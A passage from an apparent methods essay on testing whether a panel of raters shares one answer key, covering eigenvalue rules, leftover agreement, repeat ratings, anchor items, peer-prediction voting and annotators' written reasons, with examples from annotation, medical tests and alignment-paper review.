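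Belay and colleagues used texts in 18 languages that annotators had labelled for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. They had 15 datasets with enough annotators to cluster. In all 15, at least one of their three ways of training on the clusters beat training on the overall majority label, sometimes by a wide margin. On Nigerian Pidgin, for example, the best score rose from 23.5 to 71.8 out of 100.

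These gains are not evidence that the clusters are schools. The procedure sets the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators who labelled any one item, usually three, so it would usually find three groups even among people who all shared a standard. The test scores measure how well the clusters' combined predictions match the majority label, so a cluster with a minority viewpoint could be outvoted on every item without lowering the score. Belay and colleagues attribute part of clustering's advantage over modelling each annotator separately to the amount of data. One annotator of the Pidgin texts had labelled 7,982 items and another only 676, and clustering gives the model more data for people like the second by pooling their labels with those of others.

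Distances based on raw agreement also don't separate carelessness from a difference in standards. For balanced yes/no labels, kappa equals the agreement measure $g_{ij}$, so it drops when raters are careless as well as when their keys differ. For example, if two keys correlate at 0.2, two careful raters (competence 0.9) with different keys have an expected kappa of about 0.16, while two careless raters (competence 0.3) who share a key have an expected kappa of only 0.09.

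| Pair of raters | Agreement | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful A raters | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| A careful A rater and a careful B rater | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Two careless A raters | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The two careless colleagues' ratings differ more from each other than the ratings of careful members of rival schools do. Some clustering algorithms would probably group the careless raters together because their ratings are far from everyone else's, and the laboratory would then train on their mistakes as if they were a third viewpoint. The model by Anders and colleagues is less likely to make this mistake because it estimates membership and competence together, so a careless A rater can stay in school A with a large typical error.

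## Testing a panel for a second answer key

An analyst needs to test whether a panel has a single answer key before weighting the raters' votes. Fitting two keys to a panel that has only one wastes data and can make a few careless raters look like a separate school, while fitting one key when there are two removes most of the smaller school's influence. Most of the available tests check for agreement between raters that their separate competences can't explain. They differ in what they fail to detect, and they often need more shared ratings than a real panel provides.

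### Eigenvalues and the three-to-one rule

The usual test applies factor analysis to the table of correlations between raters. The analysis breaks the table down into patterns, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the variation the pattern accounts for. A single answer key produces one large eigenvalue, and a second key usually adds another, because no single set of competence scores can reproduce both schools' patterns of agreement.

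Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, lists three conditions that users of cultural consensus theory usually require before concluding that a group has one answer key. The first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, average competence should be reasonably high, and nobody's competence should be negative.

On the panel of seven A raters and three B raters, the correlations are 0.49 within a school and 0.098 across schools. With unlimited papers, the first two eigenvalues would be 4.04 and 1.88. Their ratio is 2.1, so the rule correctly rejects a single key. But small changes to the panel can make the rule give the wrong answer.

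| Panel | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio | Passes as one key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven A, three B, keys agree on 60% of papers | 4.04 | 1.88 | 2.1 | No |
| Seven A, three B, keys agree on 80% | 4.63 | 1.29 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Eight A, two B, keys agree on 60% | 4.48 | 1.44 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Ten raters with one key, each matching it 70% of the time | 2.44 | 0.84 | 2.9 | No |

The second panel passes even though a single-key model would halve its B raters' influence. The fourth panel's raters all share a key, but it fails because these eigenvalues include each rater's perfect correlation with themselves. The kind of factor analysis that Anders and colleagues use fits only the correlations between different raters. It would find no second factor in the fourth panel, but the second and third panels would still pass.

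Average competence doesn't help much in detecting a second key either. A single-key model gives the panel in the top row an average of 0.53, but ten mediocre raters who share a key could produce the same figure. Researchers also apply the conditions unevenly. Aunger points to a 1994 study by Iannucci and Romney that claimed a consensus with a ratio of around 2.5 and an average competence below 0.54, while Romney and colleagues had hesitated to call their students' general knowledge a cultural pattern at an average of 0.54.

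### Negative scores

A rater with a negative score on the first factor tends to oppose the dominant pattern. On the panel of ten, B raters get negative scores only if the two keys agree on fewer than half of the papers. If the keys agree on 60% of the papers, B raters' scores are positive and a third the size of an A rater's, so checking for negative scores does not reveal the second key.

It does catch one kind of division that the eigenvalue ratio misses completely. Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, analysed how US senators voted in 2005–2006 on 19 issues that mattered to trade unions. The first factor accounted for 92% of the variation, 25 times as much as the next. By the ratio rule, the Senate had an overwhelming consensus. But more than half of the senators had negative scores. (Which side comes out negative is arbitrary, because a factor has no natural direction.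 The warning sign is that large scores of both signs occur.)

The earlier formula for excess agreement, $(1-r^2)\,c_ic_j$, explains the high ratio. If two keys are exact opposites, $r$ is −1 and there is no excess. A single-key model can then fit the votes perfectly by treating one party as people who reliably give the wrong answer.

Mueller and Veinott then fitted a model that sorts people into groups, each with its own answer key. They chose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters. They gave the model no information about party membership, but it produced two Republican groups and two Democratic ones, with only one Republican placed among the Democrats. The number of groups probably depends on their assumption that a senator departs from the group's position about 5% of the time. Assuming a lower rate would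 tend to split the parties further.

Mueller and Veinott also reanalysed the Guatemalan judgments about hot and cold medicine, where the standard test had found no consensus. Their model sorted 24 women into two groups, who agreed about the treatment of 13 diseases and disagreed about the other 14. Among the disputed diseases, one group tended to favor hot treatments for the contagious ones (a correlation of 0.79), and the other cold treatments (−0.85). The second correlation largely follows from the first, since the groups gave opposite answers to a two-way question. But the model did not use the judgments about contagion to form the groups, so the strong link is decent evidence that the groups were real. Romney and colleagues had found that even the informants with positive scores did not share one key. Both results make sense if the women had two loose tendencies rather than two firm sets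 of rules.

### Agreement left over after the fit

Another test fits the single-key model, then subtracts the agreement rate the model predicts for each pair of raters from the pair's actual rate. Two B raters agree on 74.5% of papers, while the model predicts 51%. Because the test gives a result for each pair, it seems to show which raters belong to the second school.

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, found that leftover correlations often point to the wrong pair of tests. They simulated 504,000 sets of results from four yes/no medical tests, in which the first two tests tended to make the same mistakes on patients who had the disease. They then fitted a model that assumes independent mistakes. Across the fits that converged, the leftover correlations flagged the first two tests 12.1%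 of the time and the other two, whose mistakes were independent, 64.9% of the time.

This happens because the model tends to fit the pair that agrees most. In one setting, all four tests were 90% accurate on both sick and healthy patients. The shared mistakes raised agreement between the first two tests to 87%, compared with 82% for every other pair. The fitted model predicted 86% agreement for the first pair, close to the actual 87%, by overestimating how well those tests detected the disease. It predicted only 79% for the last two tests, so their actual 82% looked too high. The check did work in some settings where the last two tests were much more accurate than the first two, because the model then fit the more accurate pair.

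A divided panel has the same problem, because the excess agreement appears in whichever school differs from the fitted answer key. This agreement can therefore reveal a division, but not which school is wrong.

As a test of the whole model, Okkaoglu and colleagues also counted how often at least one pair looked wrong. This happened in 74.3% of the fits, but in only 58.5% of those with 500 patients. Few laboratories will get their experts to rate 500 papers each, though a panel of more than four experts provides more pairs to check than four tests do.

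### How many papers the test needs

Suppose two B raters have both rated $n$ papers. If the single-key model were right, they would agree on 51% of papers on average, with a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The real gap, measured in standard errors, is

$$\frac{0.745-0.51}{0.5/\sqrt{n}}=0.47\sqrt{n}$$

This comes to 2.1 standard errors with 20 shared papers and 3.3 with 50.

Twenty papers are barely enough for this test. Two raters would have to agree on at least 15 of them to exceed the single-key model's prediction by about two standard errors, and two B raters do so only about 60% of the time. If the single-key model were right, a pair would agree that often about 2.5% of the time, which is a reasonable false-alarm rate for one pair chosen in advance. But ten raters form 45 pairs, so an analyst who checks them all should expect to find about one such pair by chance.

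Looking at three B raters together gives a stronger test. They agree unanimously on 62% of papers ($0.85^3+0.15^3$), while the single-key model predicts 26% ($0.57^3+0.43^3$). With 20 papers, the gap is about 3.6 standard errors, which would be convincing if the analyst had named the three raters beforehand, for example because they trained in the same group.

All of this assumes that the raters see the same papers, but many projects send each item to only a few people. If each paper goes to three of the ten raters at random, a given pair shares one paper in 15 on average, so it takes about 300 papers and 900 ratings for each pair to share 20. Having all ten raters rate the same 20 papers takes 200 ratings. The laboratory could get enough overlap by giving everyone a common set of 50 papers and dividing up the rest.

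The number of papers needed grows quickly as the answer keys become more similar. This table shows how many are needed for the actual and predicted agreement of two B raters to differ by three standard errors.

| Papers on which the keys agree | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement | Shared papers needed | Total papers if each goes to three of ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51% | 74.5% | 41 | 615 |
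| 80% | 59% | 74.5% | 89 | 1,335 |
| 95% | 70% | 74.5% | 875 | 13,125 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are calculated as if the predicted agreement were known, when the analyst has to estimate it from the same ratings. At 95% overlap the test is impractical for most panels, but missing the second key also does little harm. The 80% row is the main concern, because missing the second key still does a lot of harm and few panels of experts would rate 89 papers in common.

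### Comparing the panel with simulated panels

A posterior predictive check compares the panel's ratings with ratings simulated from the single-key model, instead of relying on a fixed rule like the ratio of three. The analyst fits the model, draws a set of competences and correct labels from the posterior distribution, and uses them to simulate a table of ratings with the same number of raters and papers and the same pattern of missing ratings as the real table. The analyst repeats the draw and simulation several hundred times, then calculates a statistic, such as the second eigenvalue, for each simulated table and for the real one. If the real value is higher than almost all of the simulated values, a single key probably does not explain the ratings.

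This also accounts for searching through 45 pairs. The analyst can record the largest leftover agreement between any pair in each simulated table, then compare the real table's largest value with these simulated maximums.

Anders and colleagues plot all the eigenvalues from 500 simulated tables against the real ones. In their simulation with three cultures, a one-culture model reproduced only the first large eigenvalue, and a two-culture model only the first two. Models with three and four cultures reproduced the whole pattern, so they chose three, the smallest number that worked. Allowing some items to be harder than others did not change which models passed. For continuous ratings, this follows from their theorem on correlations, which holds however difficult the items are. The check can therefore distinguish papers that are hard to judge from papers on which two schools disagree, whereas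 an overall measure of disagreement could not.

Anders and colleagues judge by eye whether the simulated and real patterns match, so two analysts could disagree about a borderline case. Average agreement across all pairs would be a poor statistic to compare, because nearly any fitted model will reproduce it. A panel with a second key can also pass if it has too little data. With 20 papers, the simulated eigenvalues vary so widely that the panel's own eigenvalues can easily fall within their range.

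### Rival explanations that fit equally well

Suppose the analyst is sure from the test that the B raters agree too often for a model with one key and independent mistakes. The analyst can either add a second key or keep one key and add a term that lets the B raters' mistakes be correlated. For the panel of ten, both models can reproduce the frequency of every pattern of votes exactly, but a B rater's accuracy is 85% under the first and 57% under the second.

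Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that estimated error rates for medical tests can be biased if the analyst assumes the wrong kind of dependence between the tests. When there are only a few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which one is wrong. A National Institutes of Health summary calls choosing between competing models "generally nearly impossible", but knowing the true answer for even a small share of cases makes the estimates much less sensitive to that choice.

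These tests usually don't work with only three yes/no raters, because the single-key model normally fits their ratings exactly and leaves no excess agreement to examine. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the exact formulas for three diagnostic tests and warns that they "clearly have no basis" when mistakes are not independent. A laboratory whose three experts made related mistakes would still get a precise-looking competence estimate for each expert, and the model's fit would not reveal the problem.

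One way to avoid choosing in advance which raters are linked is to include a term for every pair and use priors that pull small terms towards zero. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in simulations in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. It did reasonably well when tests were linked only among diseased patients, but the fitting procedure often failed to converge when the links were more complicated. A divided panel would probably be one of the harder cases, because B raters depart together from A's key both on papers A approves and on papers A rejects. Even if the fit succeeded, the model would treat the B raters' shared standard as correlated error.

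### Differences in competence that are only luck

Before giving raters different weights, the analyst should also check whether their competence scores differ by more than chance. Hruschka and Maupin (2013), in *Competence, Agreement, and Luck*, build on Weller's finding that the consensus model gives equally competent people different competence scores, sometimes very different ones. They provide a test of whether the variation is real, with tables of cut-offs for datasets of different sizes.

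Equally good raters can get very different scores by chance. Suppose ten raters each match the same key 85% of the time, and each rates 20 papers. Even if the analyst knew the key, the highest scorer would typically get about 19 papers right and the lowest about 14. Based on those scores, the highest scorer would get more than three times the weight of the lowest.

This test doesn't replace a test for a second key. On the panel of ten, the apparent gap between A raters (0.70) and B raters (0.14) is not due to chance, and with enough papers the test would show that. An analyst who had already assumed a single key would then have statistical support for discounting three competent raters.

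Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose an alternative to the eigenvalue ratio. They ask how much better the estimated key and competences predict people's answers than guessing does. Lacy (2013), in *CCMPRE*, provides software for measures of this kind, scaled from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$\text{reduction in error}=1-\frac{\text{errors using the key}}{\text{errors from guessing}}$$

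The share of errors a key removes is easier to interpret than a ratio of eigenvalues. On the panel of ten, guessing is wrong about half of the time and A's key mispredicts 23.4% of the votes, so the key removes 53% of the errors. But ten raters who shared a key and matched it 77% of the time would give nearly the same figure. The measure is much more informative when the analyst calculates it for each rater and tries a second key. For a B rater, A's key removes 14% of the errors and B's key removes 70%. The comparison should use papers that were not used to estimate either key, because an extra key nearly always improves the fit to the papers used to estimate it.

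### Aunger's objection to a single culture

Aunger has a more basic objection, that a single set of answers may not represent a group at all. He tested the consensus method on interviews in which 450 people in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said which foods they avoided. The consensus changed each time he analyzed a different subset of the people or questions, or coded the answers differently. Random samples from one ethnic group produced consensus answers that varied nearly as much as those from different ethnic groups. A person's estimated competence also depended on who else was in the sample.

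Aunger acknowledges that referees disputed whether these procedures matched normal practice, and that he broke some of its unwritten rules, for example by recoding some answers as missing. Some of the instability may also be sampling error, which is a reason to report the uncertainty rather than abandon the method. The method also doesn't always find a consensus, and it found none in the Guatemalan judgments about hot and cold medicine. Later models that allow for several cultures dropped the assumption that Aunger attacked.

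Those replies don't address his point about who is in the sample. He writes that, without some outside reason for choosing a group, "it is not clear which group provides the relevant comparison." A model with several answer keys can describe each group on a panel, but the laboratory still decides whom to invite.

Aunger also warns that high agreement can arise without a shared body of belief. He cites a study by Boster and Weller in which Americans, who have no tradition of classifying foods as "hot" or "cold", did so about as consistently as people whose culture has one. The Americans seem to have relied on spiciness and serving temperature. Raters of alignment papers could likewise pass every test for a single answer key because they all respond to how well written a paper is.

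### Consensus theory applied to language models

An analysis can easily remove the evidence of a second key. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, for example, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied consensus theory to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, corruption and trust. For ten countries, they compared human answers with those of ten language models, using six prompts per model. They labelled five of the countries "multi-culture" because of their ethnic diversity, but still fitted a single key to each country's answers on each subject.

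Pothugunta and Lalor measured the strength of a consensus by the first factor's share of the variation. In the multi-culture countries, this share was higher for the models than for people on 10 of 12 subjects. They interpret some of these gaps as models exaggerating a human consensus, which is probably right for some of them. But the share for people could be low either because they follow one answer key loosely or because they follow two different keys. On the panel of seven and three, the first factor accounts for 40% of the variation, and ten raters who shared one key and matched it 79% of the time would give the same 40%. The second eigenvalue would distinguish the two panels, since it is 1.88 for the divided panel and 0.66 for the other. Pothugunta and Lalor note in their limitations that a low ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second indicates a lack of consensus, but their main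 results don't include these ratios.

Their competence score has a further problem. They take each respondent's loading (the person's score on the first factor), remove its sign, and divide it by a value near the top of the group's range:

$$\text{competence}_n=\frac{|v_n|}{\text{99th percentile of }|v|}$$

They then use these competences as weights when averaging everyone's answers into a consensus.

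The signs of the loadings need some adjustment because a factor's direction is arbitrary. The usual remedy is to reverse all the signs if most of the loadings are negative. Taking each loading's absolute value instead makes a respondent who opposes the consensus look like one who supports it. Suppose seven people consistently give one set of answers and three give the opposite. Their loadings are all the same size, so all ten receive a competence of 1. If the seven answer a question with a 9 and the three with a 2, the computed consensus is 6.9, an answer nobody gave. Applied to the senators' votes, the formula would give many members of both parties high scores for competence in the same consensus.

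Pothugunta and Lalor sensibly warn that a high competence means closeness to the majority's answers, not better cultural knowledge, but this doesn't hold for someone whose negative loading has become positive. Without the original signs, it is hard to judge how often this happened. It may have been rare, because most people's answers correlate positively when nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions and low answers to others.

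Dividing by the 99th percentile also hides weak agreement. If ten people share a key and are equally competent, they all score 1, whether they match the key 60% of the time or 95%. The formula therefore makes two of the three usual conditions uninformative, because no score can be negative and a high average no longer means that people know the key well. An analyst who keeps the original signs and reports the second eigenvalue alongside the first can still apply both conditions with almost no extra work.

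## Measuring competence without relying on agreement

The tests for a second key rely on finding raters who agree with one another too often, so they cannot work when only one expert dissents. In that case, the ratings determine only the product $rc$, where $r$ is the key correlation and $c$ is the dissenter's competence. This product was 0.14 in the earlier example.

To separate a rater's competence from their viewpoint, the laboratory has to collect evidence beyond ordinary ratings. It could ask the rater to rate some papers again, predict colleagues' ratings, or write down reasons for others to review. It could also mix in papers whose correct label it already knows.

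### Rating the same paper twice

Suppose the laboratory gives the dissenter a paper he rated some weeks ago, without showing him his first verdict. If his mistakes on the two occasions are unrelated, his second reading is equivalent to a reading by a second dissenter with the same key and the same competence. The rate at which his two verdicts agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, is therefore $c^2$. If he repeats his verdict on 74.5% of papers, his competence is 0.7, and dividing the product, 0.14, by 0.7 gives a key correlation of 0.2. A careless member of school A with the same product would repeat his verdict on only 51% of papers. With twenty repeated papers, the two repeat rates differ by about two standard errors.

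The formula assumes that a rater's mistakes are independent from one reading to the next, but someone who misunderstands a statistical test today will probably misunderstand it again next month. A rater's settled verdict on a paper is the one he would give on most readings. Let $q$ be how reliably a single rating matches his settled verdict, and $h$ how well his settled verdicts match his school's key, both measured on the same scale as competence. Then $c=hq$, and repeat ratings reveal only $q$.

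With $q=0.7$, the remaining factors multiply to $rh=0.2$. The dissenter may be applying a rival key faithfully ($r=0.2$, $h=1$), or he may belong to school A and have a fixed misunderstanding that makes his settled verdict wrong on 40% of papers ($r=1$, $h=0.2$).

An expert's consistency when rating the same papers twice sets an upper limit on his competence. If he contradicts himself on half of them, he is unreliable by the standards of any school of thought. Perfect consistency doesn't show that he is competent, though, because he would also be perfectly consistent if he rejected every paper.

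In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers labeled 50 items from each of four language datasets twice, two weeks apart. The items were ones on which the original annotators had disagreed. The 16 people who finished everything repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched another person's label 66.7% of the time.

If the raters had all shared one key and made the same kinds of mistakes, those two figures would be equal. So inconsistency would account for about 26 of the 33 points of disagreement between people, and differences in standards or strictness for about 7. Those 7 points are a small share, given that one task was judging offensiveness.

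Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to use the two figures to classify individual items. An item would be subjective if people disagreed with one another but stuck to their own answers. If they also contradicted themselves, the item would be ambiguous or difficult, or their work would be poor. To test this scheme, two researchers labelled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relation to the agreement figures, and Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment failed to validate the scheme.

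The test was weak because the two researchers agreed poorly with each other (their kappa was 0.02 on one task and at best 0.47). Each item's self-agreement also came from only 16 people, so its standard error is about 11 points. The comparison is more trustworthy for a whole panel than for a single paper.

The delay before raters see the items again also matters. In the same article, a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers found only 56 that reported self-agreement, and most of those repeated the items within one session, when people may remember their answers. Two earlier studies found that self-agreement falls as the delay grows. However, a long delay gives raters time to change their standards, and every change counts as carelessness in the formula.

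This seems to have happened in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), where two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more closely than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first scores. That could not happen if both annotators' standards and the amount of noise had stayed the same, so either the annotators had become more careful or their standards had moved closer together. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels people gave the same texts before and after gaining experience, so a changed label there may be an improvement.

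An expert can also be consistent about one part of a judgment and inconsistent about another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each segment. The expert annotated each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries stayed in much the same places (kappa between 0.47 and 0.73), but the labels often changed (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had invented them.

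When the expert's labels changed in two of the myths, they kept much the same sequence of functions but started them one step earlier or later. A single consistency score would have made this expert look careless, although part of the inconsistency probably came from a vague line between neighbouring categories. Three language models repeated their own labels more often (0.50 to 0.85), though their runs followed one another almost immediately. With only one human reader, we can't tell how typical the expert's pattern is. But a laboratory could easily ask raters to judge separately whether a paper is correct and whether it matters, and measure self-agreement on each.

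Raters are no more consistent on the kind of data that trains reward models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 choices between pairs of AI responses after three days, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were less consistent, so the study tested its models only on the "much better" ones. This filter is sensible if close calls are just noise, but papers on which two schools disagree may often be close calls, and the same filter would remove them.

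*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests changing something irrelevant between two ratings of the same pair of responses to find out why a rater is inconsistent. A rater whose choice flips when the responses swap places is probably not reading them carefully. One whose repeated choices agree no more often than chance, even when nothing changes, probably had no opinion.

### Papers with known answers

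An anchor item has a correct label that the laboratory knows without asking any raters. The laboratory could plant a flaw in a sound paper, such as a sign error in a derivation. It could also write a proof that software can check, or use a result it has privately tried to replicate. Anchors should look like the other papers so that raters don't take special care over them.

On anchors, the laboratory can measure competence by counting. Suppose the dissenter labels 34 of 40 correctly, so that $p=0.85$ and $c=0.7$. His ratings of the other papers have already supplied the product, which gives

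$$r=\frac{rc}{c}=\frac{0.14}{0.70}=0.20$$

The two keys therefore agree on 60% of papers, and he is a competent expert with a different standard. If he had labelled only 23 anchors correctly, his competence would be 0.15 and $r$ would be 0.93, and he would most likely be a careless member of school A. The anchors thus show whether a lone dissenter is careless or has a different standard. They can also reveal a fixed misunderstanding, which repeat ratings cannot, as long as some anchors depend on the misunderstood point.

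These estimates are rough on a panel of realistic size. With 40 anchors, a competence of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11. The product is less certain. With 50 contested papers, its standard error is about 0.14, as large as the estimate itself. The laboratory would learn that the dissenter is competent well before it learned how far his standard differs from A's.

The calculation needs two assumptions, and the harder one to defend is that skill on anchors carries over to contested papers, since anchors are crisp by design and most contested papers are fuzzy. Suppose the expert catches 85% of planted errors but matches his own key on only 70% of fuzzy papers, which makes his competence on those papers 0.4. The true key correlation is then $0.14/0.4=0.35$, and the laboratory's estimate of 0.20 overstates how much the schools differ.

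Repeat ratings provide a partial check on competence. If a rater repeats his verdict on only 58% of contested papers, his competence on those papers can't exceed 0.4, however well he did on the anchors. The laboratory could also plant flaws in the contested papers and check whether the rater noticed them, whatever he thought of each paper as a whole.

The other assumption is that the rater's own school accepts the anchors' labels. If those labels correlate with the rater's key at $r_a$, the rater's expected score on the anchors is

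$$r_a\,c$$

instead of $c$. When B's key rejects a quarter of the "known" labels, $r_a$ is 0.5, and an expert with a competence of 0.7 scores 0.35. In the worst case, senior members of school A label a batch of ordinary papers and the laboratory treats their labels as the truth. Then $r_a$ equals $r$, the dissenter scores 0.14, and the formula returns a key correlation of exactly 1. This repeats the single-key model's mistake, but now the laboratory has what looks like independent proof that he is careless.

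Many projects use expert opinion as the standard for checking raters. In *Play Favorites* (2025), an in-house team rated AI outputs, and a second team with more expertise and more training in the guidelines labelled a random sample of 210 of them. The first team matched these "gold" labels 91% of the time on average. This is good evidence that both teams applied the guidelines in the same way, which was the purpose of the check, but it would not be evidence of competence if the guidelines themselves were in dispute.

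*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares repeated items with expert-labeled items as ways of monitoring people who choose between AI outputs. In its analysis, repeated items detect poor work better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when people are split nearly evenly. This is because, on an evenly split pair, conscientious raters and raters who choose at random both disagree with the expert about half of the time, but conscientious raters usually make the same choice when they see the pair again.

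A better anchor has a label that comes from outside the ratings. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) analyses data with such labels. In one of its datasets, 25 dermatologists judged from photographs whether skin lesions were malignant, and a biopsy had established the answer in every case. In another, gallery owners and students guessed the prices of 90 artworks whose asking prices the researchers knew. But an asking price can only show whether a gallery owner knows the market, and two critics could both guess every price correctly and still disagree about which paintings are good. Similarly, an expert's record at predicting replications doesn't show whether their view of what matters in alignment research is right.

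Even anchors with undisputed labels can favor one school. If all of them contain statistical errors, experimentalists will do better than equally careful theorists, while anchors made from broken proofs would favor the theorists. The two schools could each contribute half of the anchors and remove any whose label either school rejects, which would make the set fair but probably easy.

Catch items are the extreme case, because no school of thought could dispute their right answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for example, showed annotators pairs of identical responses to see whether they would notice. But catch items test only attention, so passing them reveals little about how well someone judges research.

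### Predicting the other raters

Sometimes a minority disagrees because its members know something the others don't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a rule that can find such a minority from a single question, without any record of people's past performance. As *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) describes it, each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give it. The rule then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose share of the votes is larger than the average prediction.

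One factual question about the deception paper is whether any of its test questions also appear in its training data. Suppose that 90% of reviewers will see no sign of overlap if the data are clean, and 60% will still see none if there is overlap, because the evidence is in an appendix that few people read. Before reading, the reviewers consider the two possibilities equally likely.

A reviewer who sees no sign of overlap thinks the data are clean with probability $0.9/(0.9+0.6)=60\%$ and votes "clean". That reviewer expects the share of "clean" votes to be

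$$0.6\times90\%+0.4\times60\%=78\%$$

A reviewer who has found the evidence thinks there is only a 20% chance that the data are clean, and so votes "overlap". By the same calculation, this reviewer expects 66% of reviewers to vote "clean".

Ten reviewers voted six to four for "clean", although there is in fact overlap. On average, they had predicted that 73% would vote "clean" and 27% "overlap". "Overlap" got 40%, more than predicted, so the rule correctly picks it.

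The rule works because both predictions lie between the 60% who vote "clean" when there is overlap and the 90% who do so when there is none. The actual share is therefore below the average prediction when there is overlap and above it when there is none. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) states the general theorem for two possible answers and two kinds of evidence. With only ten reviewers, though, two more votes for "clean" would reverse the result.

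McCoy and Prelec built a full statistical model on the same idea and tested it on 490 questions with known answers, about state capitals, art prices, skin lesions and general knowledge. When applied to one question at a time, the model made 27% fewer errors than majority voting. When they removed the predictions, its answers were almost identical to the majority's.

They also fitted a version to many questions at once, in which an expert is someone more likely to receive evidence that points to the right answer. Its estimates of people's expertise, made without an answer sheet, had an impressive correlation of 0.79 with their true accuracy, but a cultural consensus model that used only the votes reached 0.74. On these questions, the predictions helped much more with finding the right answer than with finding the experts.

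*Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (2021) uses people's predictions to rank the possible answers to a question. It recovered the correct answer to one question even though only three respondents, a very small minority, gave that answer. The method might therefore favor a single dissenter on a panel of six on a question of fact, if the majority's predictions are inaccurate enough.

None of this applies when raters differ in their standards. McCoy and Prelec cite an experiment that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". About half said yes, and those students predicted that 61% of others would agree to it, while the students who refused predicted 30%. The average prediction was about 45%, below the actual share, so wearing the sign is surprisingly popular. But there is no fact about whether students ought to wear it, and the result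 only shows that the students who refused misjudged their classmates by more than the others did.

The same thing can happen on the panel of ten. Say that the seven A raters pass a paper and the three B raters reject it, all correctly by their own keys. If A raters expect 80% of the panel to pass it and B raters expect 60%, the average prediction is 74%, which is above the actual 70%, and the paper fails. If they expect 70% and 50%, the average is 64% and the paper passes. The experts' opinions and votes are the same in both cases.

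Predictions can still help with a lone dissenter if the laboratory instead asks him how school A will rate each paper. Suppose his predictions match A's key on 85% of papers, although his own votes match it on only 57%. He must then be reading the papers closely enough to apply A's standard, and departing from it deliberately when he votes. This doesn't show that he applies his own standard accurately or that it is a good one. The laboratory would learn less from poor predictions, since he may never have studied school A's work.

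McCoy and Prelec had data of this kind. The gallery owners and the students each predicted how both groups would price the artworks, but the analysis used only people's predictions about their own group.

### Written reasons and who reviews them

The most direct way to learn why an expert dissents is to ask. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses annotators' reasons to separate errors from legitimate variation in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements, taken from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label.

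At least a month later, the same four people read all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason for it.

For example, one text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the annotators had to decide whether it followed that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction, because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." On rereading, that annotator rejected the reason, since the lowest price does not show what the highest price is. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so a majority vote among those three would have kept a reason that its own author had withdrawn as a mistake.

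By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. Removing them reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. So errors were common, but most of the variation remained after the annotators had corrected themselves.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether other people can find these errors. They ranked the labels by how many of the other annotators' judgments supported the reasons given for them, with the least supported first. This ranking had an average precision of 46.5, where a perfect ranking would score 100 and a random one about 15. Ranking the labels by how many of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them scored only 32.5, but ranking them by how many of the four annotators had chosen them scored 40.8. Most of the advantage over the crowd therefore came from using trained annotators, and less came from reading their reasons.

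The definition of an error can miss real mistakes and can also count reasons that were not mistakes. An annotator with a fixed misunderstanding will approve the same bad reason again. And since the annotators saw everybody's reasons before judging their own, some may have rejected their own to agree with a majority rather than because they noticed a mistake.

People also seem to differ in how readily they withdraw a reason. *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, by Chew, Eckman and colleagues, reanalyses the VariErr data using two definitions of error, departing from the consensus label and rejecting one's own earlier reason. The annotators departed from the consensus at similar rates but differed greatly in how often they rejected their own reasons. By the model's estimates, a typical annotator did so for about 7% of labels, compared with 21% for one a standard deviation more self-critical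 and 2% for one a standard deviation less. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators. Still, a laboratory that treated self-rejection as incompetence would probably penalise its most honest experts.

The reanalysis also supports keeping the two definitions apart. People departed from the consensus most on ambiguous items, where several readings were possible, and they tended to stand by those departures. On these items, the odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high, while the odds of rejecting one's own reason were about a third lower. The first figure is partly circular, because the measure of ambiguity came from the annotations themselves.

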